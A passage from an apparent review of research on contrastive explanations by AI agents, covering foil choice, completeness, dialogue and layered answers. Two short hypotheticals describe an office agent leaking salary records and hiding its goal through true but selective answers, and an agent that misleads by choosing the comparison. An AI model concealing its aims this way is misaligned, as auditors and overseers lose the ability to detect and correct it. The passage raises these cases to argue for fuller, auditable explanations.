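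The rows also combine different comparisons. Winikoff and *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* compared contrastive explanations with something close to a full account, but Omeiza compared them with a plain answer of about a sentence. The accountability result, which may matter most to an investigator, comes only from Omeiza's experiment, so nobody has shown that a contrastive answer is better than a full account for deciding who was at fault.

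The studies also measured different kinds of trust. Winikoff asked about a particular robot or drone, Omeiza asked about self-driving cars in general, and the survey on automated decisions asked about willingness to act on the program's decisions. An explanation could easily affect one of these without affecting the others.

### Who supplied the foil?

A contrastive explanation should help most when its foil is the alternative the listener has in mind. In most of these experiments, somebody or something else chose it:

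| Source of the foil | Experiments |
|---|---|
| The researchers | Winikoff; Omeiza; *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*; Narayanan and colleagues |
| The agent, using its second-best action | Amitai and colleagues; Septon and colleagues |
| A model of what people would choose | Buçinca and colleagues (main contrastive group) |
| The participants | Krarup and colleagues; Buçinca and colleagues (one group) |

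Krarup's users chose their own foils, but the study had no group without a contrast. Amitai and colleagues assumed that an agent's second-best action is the most relevant alternative for an observer. This may often be true of a good driver, but an agent with strange priorities will also rank a strange action second.

Foils chosen by researchers seem to have worked best when they were obvious. In Omeiza's captions, the foil was often that the car carried on, which is what most passengers expect. The foil was also obvious in the three decisions for which people liked a contrastive explanation at least as much as a complete one. Someone who applies for a loan hopes to get it, a driver expects to arrive at the usual time, and a patient hopes not to be at high risk. It is much less clear what someone expects instead of a particular film recommendation, and there people liked the contrastive explanation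 less than the complete one. This fits Winikoff's suggestion that people dislike a contrastive explanation when it has the wrong foil. But the three decisions were also all bad news about something important, which could equally have made people want a short answer about what had gone wrong.

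## When does a contrastive answer leave out what the listener needs?

A contrastive answer works when the listener has the same two actions in mind as the explainer and already knows what those actions have in common. Otherwise, the answer may be true but unhelpful.

### Wrong foils and competing foils

A contrastive answer fails most obviously when the system guesses the wrong foil. Winikoff's pancake robot, for example, explained its use of a spatula to people who were probably wondering about its timing. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a system that guesses foils in an office run by if-then rules. Alice's rules turn the status light outside the meeting room orange when the room is occupied and green when it is free. Bob's rule turns every status light blue if rain is forecast for lunchtime.

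One morning, Alice is looking for a free room, finds the light off and asks why. The system correctly guesses that she expected green and explains that there was motion in the room or the door was open. If it had guessed blue, it would have told her that no rain was forecast, which would not have helped her.

Listeners may also have different foils in mind for the same event. When the light is orange, Alice may expect green because people are leaving the meeting, while Bob expects blue because it is raining. The system can answer each of them separately. But it can also read its answers aloud, and if Alice and Bob are together, an answer to one may not satisfy the other. Winikoff's combined answer for an unstated foil would cover both, but it would be longer.

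A contrastive answer can address the right foil and still leave out the reason the listener needs. Herbold's system always gives the conditions of the rule that fired, so when the light is orange, it gives Alice and Bob the same reason, that the room is occupied. This answers Alice's question, because an occupied room rules out green. But Bob's rule has no condition about the room. If rain was forecast, the conditions of both rules held, and Bob needs to know why Alice's rule fired instead of his.

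### A foil that could not have happened

Suppose Alice had a rule that turned the light red during interviews, but somebody deleted it. During an interview, she asks why the light is off. Herbold and colleagues' system chooses its foils from the existing rules, so it would explain why some other colour did not appear. They acknowledge that the system does not handle deleted rules, and suggest keeping a record of them.

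Under Miller's requirement that the foil be possible, a better answer is that the light can no longer turn red. Dennis and Oren's dialogue system handles such cases. If a person expected an action because of a plan the agent does not have, the agent says that it does not know the plan, and the dialogue ends. The person then knows that their picture of the agent was wrong, which a comparison with another foil would not have shown them.

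### Causes that both alternatives share

The failures above come from a bad choice of foil. A contrastive answer can leave out the most important cause even when the foil is the one the listener had in mind.

Suppose that an office agent is leaking salary records to a rival firm. It could email the records, but it uploads them to a website instead. A technician notices and asks, "Why did you upload that file rather than email it?" The agent replies that the file was too large to email. This is true, and it is a good contrastive explanation. The agent would have had the same goal if it had emailed the file, so the goal does not explain why it chose to upload it. The technician could ask the same question about every upload in the log and learn only about file sizes, so the agent could keep its goal secret without lying.

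Lewis's and Lipton's rules, Miller's definition, Ex-Plan and Winikoff's filter all leave out causes that the fact and the foil share. They would therefore all leave out the goal, and a better algorithm would not fix this.

Winikoff's full account can also miss the goal, because it leaves out any goal that is a choice between options, such as one the agent can reach by either of two routes. If "leak the records" is at the top of the tree, with the two actions directly below it, the full account contains no desire at all. Like the contrastive answer, it gives the size of the file and any conditions for uploading. An agent accountable to auditors should probably always state its top-level goal.

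The answer would include the goal if the technician used a different foil and asked why the agent uploaded the file rather than leaving it alone, because the goal explains that difference. But people are unlikely to ask this unless the upload already looks suspicious, and Winikoff's method cannot handle the question because leaving the file alone is not an action in the tree.

A cause shared by the action and its alternative can also be an unintended fault. Imagine that a self-driving car swerves left to avoid a pedestrian and hits a parked van. A passenger asks why it went left rather than right, and the car answers that there was a cyclist on the right. The car only had to swerve because a dirty sensor had detected the pedestrian late. The answer omits the sensor because it would have led to a swerve to the right as well. Someone who hears only about the cyclist might reasonably conclude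 that the car did well.

### Which tasks need a full account?

Accident investigators need the shared causes, because fixing the sensor would have prevented both swerves. They also need the earlier history, which Winikoff's filter omits on the assumption that the questioner has no doubts about it. An investigator often starts from the last action because it did the damage, without having accepted anything that came before it.

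For some accidents, even a full account of the agent's reasons would leave out what the listener needs. Marfil and colleagues discuss robots whose plans fail because of a mistake in perception. These robots may have to recreate the scene in a simulator to work out what happened. A list of the robot's beliefs would include the false one, for example that the path was clear, but not what caused it.

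Auditors may be looking for something nobody has noticed yet, so they have no surprising action to ask about and therefore no foil.

Contrast can help with debugging, but a fault that affects every option will not show up as a difference between two of them.

People who want to learn how an agent behaves in general also need more than answers about single choices. Liao and colleagues sort users' questions into nine categories and match them to methods of explanation. For questions about how a system works overall, they list methods that describe the whole model, for example by giving the weight of each feature. A user could infer some of this from many contrastive answers, but those answers would leave out factors that never differ between the options.

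A contrastive answer should be enough for someone who knows what the agent is for, accepts that purpose, and is puzzled by one choice. It can also be enough for learning a task. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the people who learned most about choosing exercises had seen only the reasons that distinguished two exercises. But the test was about exercise, so it does not show how well they understood the AI.

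### How complete and how accurate?

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on what people need in order to understand the system itself. It distinguishes an explanation's *soundness*, how truthfully each part describes the system, from its *completeness*, how much of the system it covers. A contrastive answer can be perfectly sound, but it is designed to cover only part of the system.

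They built a program that recommended songs. It found the 15 people with the most similar taste among about 200,000 listeners, and then used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the program had chosen it. There were four versions of the explanations:

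| Soundness | Completeness | Reason given for each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real decision trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence, an overview of the process |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | Ten similar listeners, the program's confidence |
| High | Low | A sample of the real decision trees | Five similar listeners |
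| Low | High | A rule with a single feature, such as loudness | Same as in the first row |

All four groups also had a list of the features that the program could use.

Kulesza and colleagues scored people's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting their incorrect statements from their correct ones. Most people who received the medium version scored near the bottom, although the team had expected that version to do best. People given the most sound and most complete explanations earned three of the four highest scores, and only people in this group correctly described how the program chose songs. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores.

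People who received the single-feature rules gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. One of them could not understand why the program kept going back to loudness. A contrastive answer can also give only one factor, and a listener may find it just as hard to believe that nothing else mattered.

Participants were also poor at judging what was missing. At some point, all of them assumed the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the list of features was complete. When they rated how accurate and how complete their explanations were, the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Someone who hears a contrastive answer may likewise fill the gaps with guesses without realising it.

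With only four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could have changed the pattern. Sessions also lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked about every song, so people probably gave the explanations far more attention than most users would. Even so, people given the high-soundness explanations, which showed the real decision trees, expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others.

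Two later surveys, one by Winikoff and Sidorenko and one on automated decisions, also suggest that people often want more than the shortest answer. Buçinca's later experiment appears to conflict with this, but it tested different knowledge from Kulesza's. Kulesza's participants had to explain how the program worked, while Buçinca's had to do the program's task without its help.

### Can the choice of foil mislead people?

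Whoever chooses the foil can influence what the listener concludes. An agent could defend an expensive purchase by comparing it with an even more expensive one, without saying anything false.

In Buçinca's experiment, the AI's advice was deliberately wrong for 4 of the 14 decisions it helped with, and the predicted foil was then an even worse exercise. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time. They did so equally often when the AI gave every reason for its choice and no foil, so the bad foils seem to have made people neither more nor less likely to follow wrong advice. In some earlier studies, however, people relied less on an AI's mistakes when they saw a second option. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the foil is better than the AI's advice.

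One reply is that every usable explanation leaves some causes out. In *New theory on explanatory completeness*, Joanna Korman and a co-author start from the view that all explanations are incomplete and ask why people find some more complete than others. They answer that an explanation seems complete when people can represent it as a single connected model of causes and effects. If so, "The file was too large, so I uploaded it" may seem complete because it connects a cause to an effect, even if it omits another important cause.

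The reply is correct, but selection is still a problem when the listener can't see it or can't ask for something else. A contrastive answer that states its foil makes the selection easier to see than an ordinary short answer does, because it shows what the comparison was. This helps only if the listener can then choose another foil. After an accident, for example, the company that built the agent should not be the only one choosing the comparisons.

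### Letting the user choose, or guessing

The simplest way to avoid a wrong foil is to let the user name it. In Buçinca's experiment, one group chose an exercise first, and the AI then compared its advice with their choice. The table shows how this group did next to the others:

| Help from the AI | Correct answers later, without help | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Every reason for the AI's choice | 39% | 58% |
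| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People whose own choice served as the foil did not learn significantly more than those who saw every reason, or significantly less than those who saw a predicted foil. But they felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil. They had to commit to a choice 14 times and, whenever the AI chose differently, read why. Someone who asks a question unprompted, with an alternative already in mind, would probably be less bothered by this.

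An explanation can still push users towards the AI's answer when they supply the foil themselves. Earlier research had found that people follow bad advice less often if they decide before seeing it, but in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who decided first followed it as often as the others. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that arguments against a person's own choice are more persuasive. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, the explanation would lead them to abandon a correct answer.

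The user's foil can also be ambiguous. In Ex-Plan, the user names an outcome that several of the agent's plans might produce, such as getting a beer. Davies and Esfandiari have the program pick the plan whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan the agent followed. The user may have meant a different plan, and finding out would take one more question.

A system that guesses the foil spares the user this effort. Herbold's system scores each rule on four clues: how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that fired, whether the user wrote it, how often it has fired, and how often the system has explained it to the user. For Alice and the orange light, the green rule scored highest, with 0.83 out of 1. The rule that turns the lights off in the evening scored 0.45, and Bob's rule scored 0.36. However, Herbold and colleagues made up the counts of firings and past explanations.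 They also wrote all four test cases, including what Alice and Bob expected, so the tests don't show how often the system would guess correctly for real users.

Buçinca and colleagues trained their model on the choices of other people doing the same task without help. The model uses the wrong answer that people are most likely to give as its foil, so the explanation addresses a probable misconception. People learned more with these foils than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The difference may have been small because even a random exercise was usually a reasonable choice. People's answers also varied a lot, so a model of the average person must often have predicted the wrong foil. A personal model might do better, but it would need a record of each user's earlier decisions.

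People rated their experience no differently with predicted foils than with random ones, so developers cannot rely on satisfaction ratings to find out whether their system is predicting foils badly. Predicted foils also helped some people more than others. Those more inclined to consider other points of view got 52% of the later questions right, compared with 42% for the rest. Buçinca and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations for people who benefit from them, and for cases where the AI is confident.

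### Talking it through

Dennis and Oren's system does not have to guess what a person expected, because the person says so during the dialogue. In one example, a rover on Mars stops at a waypoint and does not go on to the place where it should take a sample. The dialogue runs as follows:

1. The person asks why the rover did not move on, and the rover asks why they thought it should.
2. The person names the plan they expected it to follow and, when the rover asks, the plan's conditions.
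3. They agree that the rover was at the waypoint and that it had the goal of reaching the site.
4. They disagree about whether the terrain was safe, and the rover reports when it perceived that it was not.

This approach can recover causes that a contrastive answer leaves out. Anyone who defends a plan has to state all its conditions, including its goals. If the technician had assumed that the office agent was uploading a backup, they would have to say so, and an honest agent would reply that it had no such goal.

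Explaining through dialogue can take many turns. The rover example takes 12 to establish that the terrain was unsafe. Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, but the limit on its length grows in proportion to the number of plans, the number of conditions in each plan and the length of the log. They also say that many dialogues contain digressions that would seem redundant to a person, and that they selected the published examples because these made sense. To reduce the digressions, they propose a strategy in which participants question only the points they disagree with. Davies and Esfandiari similarly complain that a user may need a long series of follow-up questions to reach the decisive factor.

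In Dennis and Oren's tests, both sides of the dialogue were programs. The method assumes that neither side forgets a belief or misapplies a rule, but real users would do both. A dialogue may also uncover only one disagreement, so the user might have to start another dialogue to find the next.

### Short answers that expand

A less demanding option is to give a short answer and let the user open a longer one. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that users could "drill up" from the reason for a particular song to a description of the whole process. Their results also suggest that users may not open the longer answer. Participants looked at the reasons for the current song almost every time, but seldom at the overview. When they did use the overview, half of them described the process correctly, a higher proportion than for any other sheet.

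People may therefore stop at the first layer even when the next one would help, just as participants in Molaei's experiment on driving incidents never asked for many of the facts they needed. Expansion saves time for users who need only the difference, but it is a poor way to deliver information they would not think to look for.

The first layer should therefore include the agent's goal if the listener might not know it. This adds only a few words to the office agent's answer: "To get the salary records to the other firm, I uploaded the file rather than emailing it, because it was too large."
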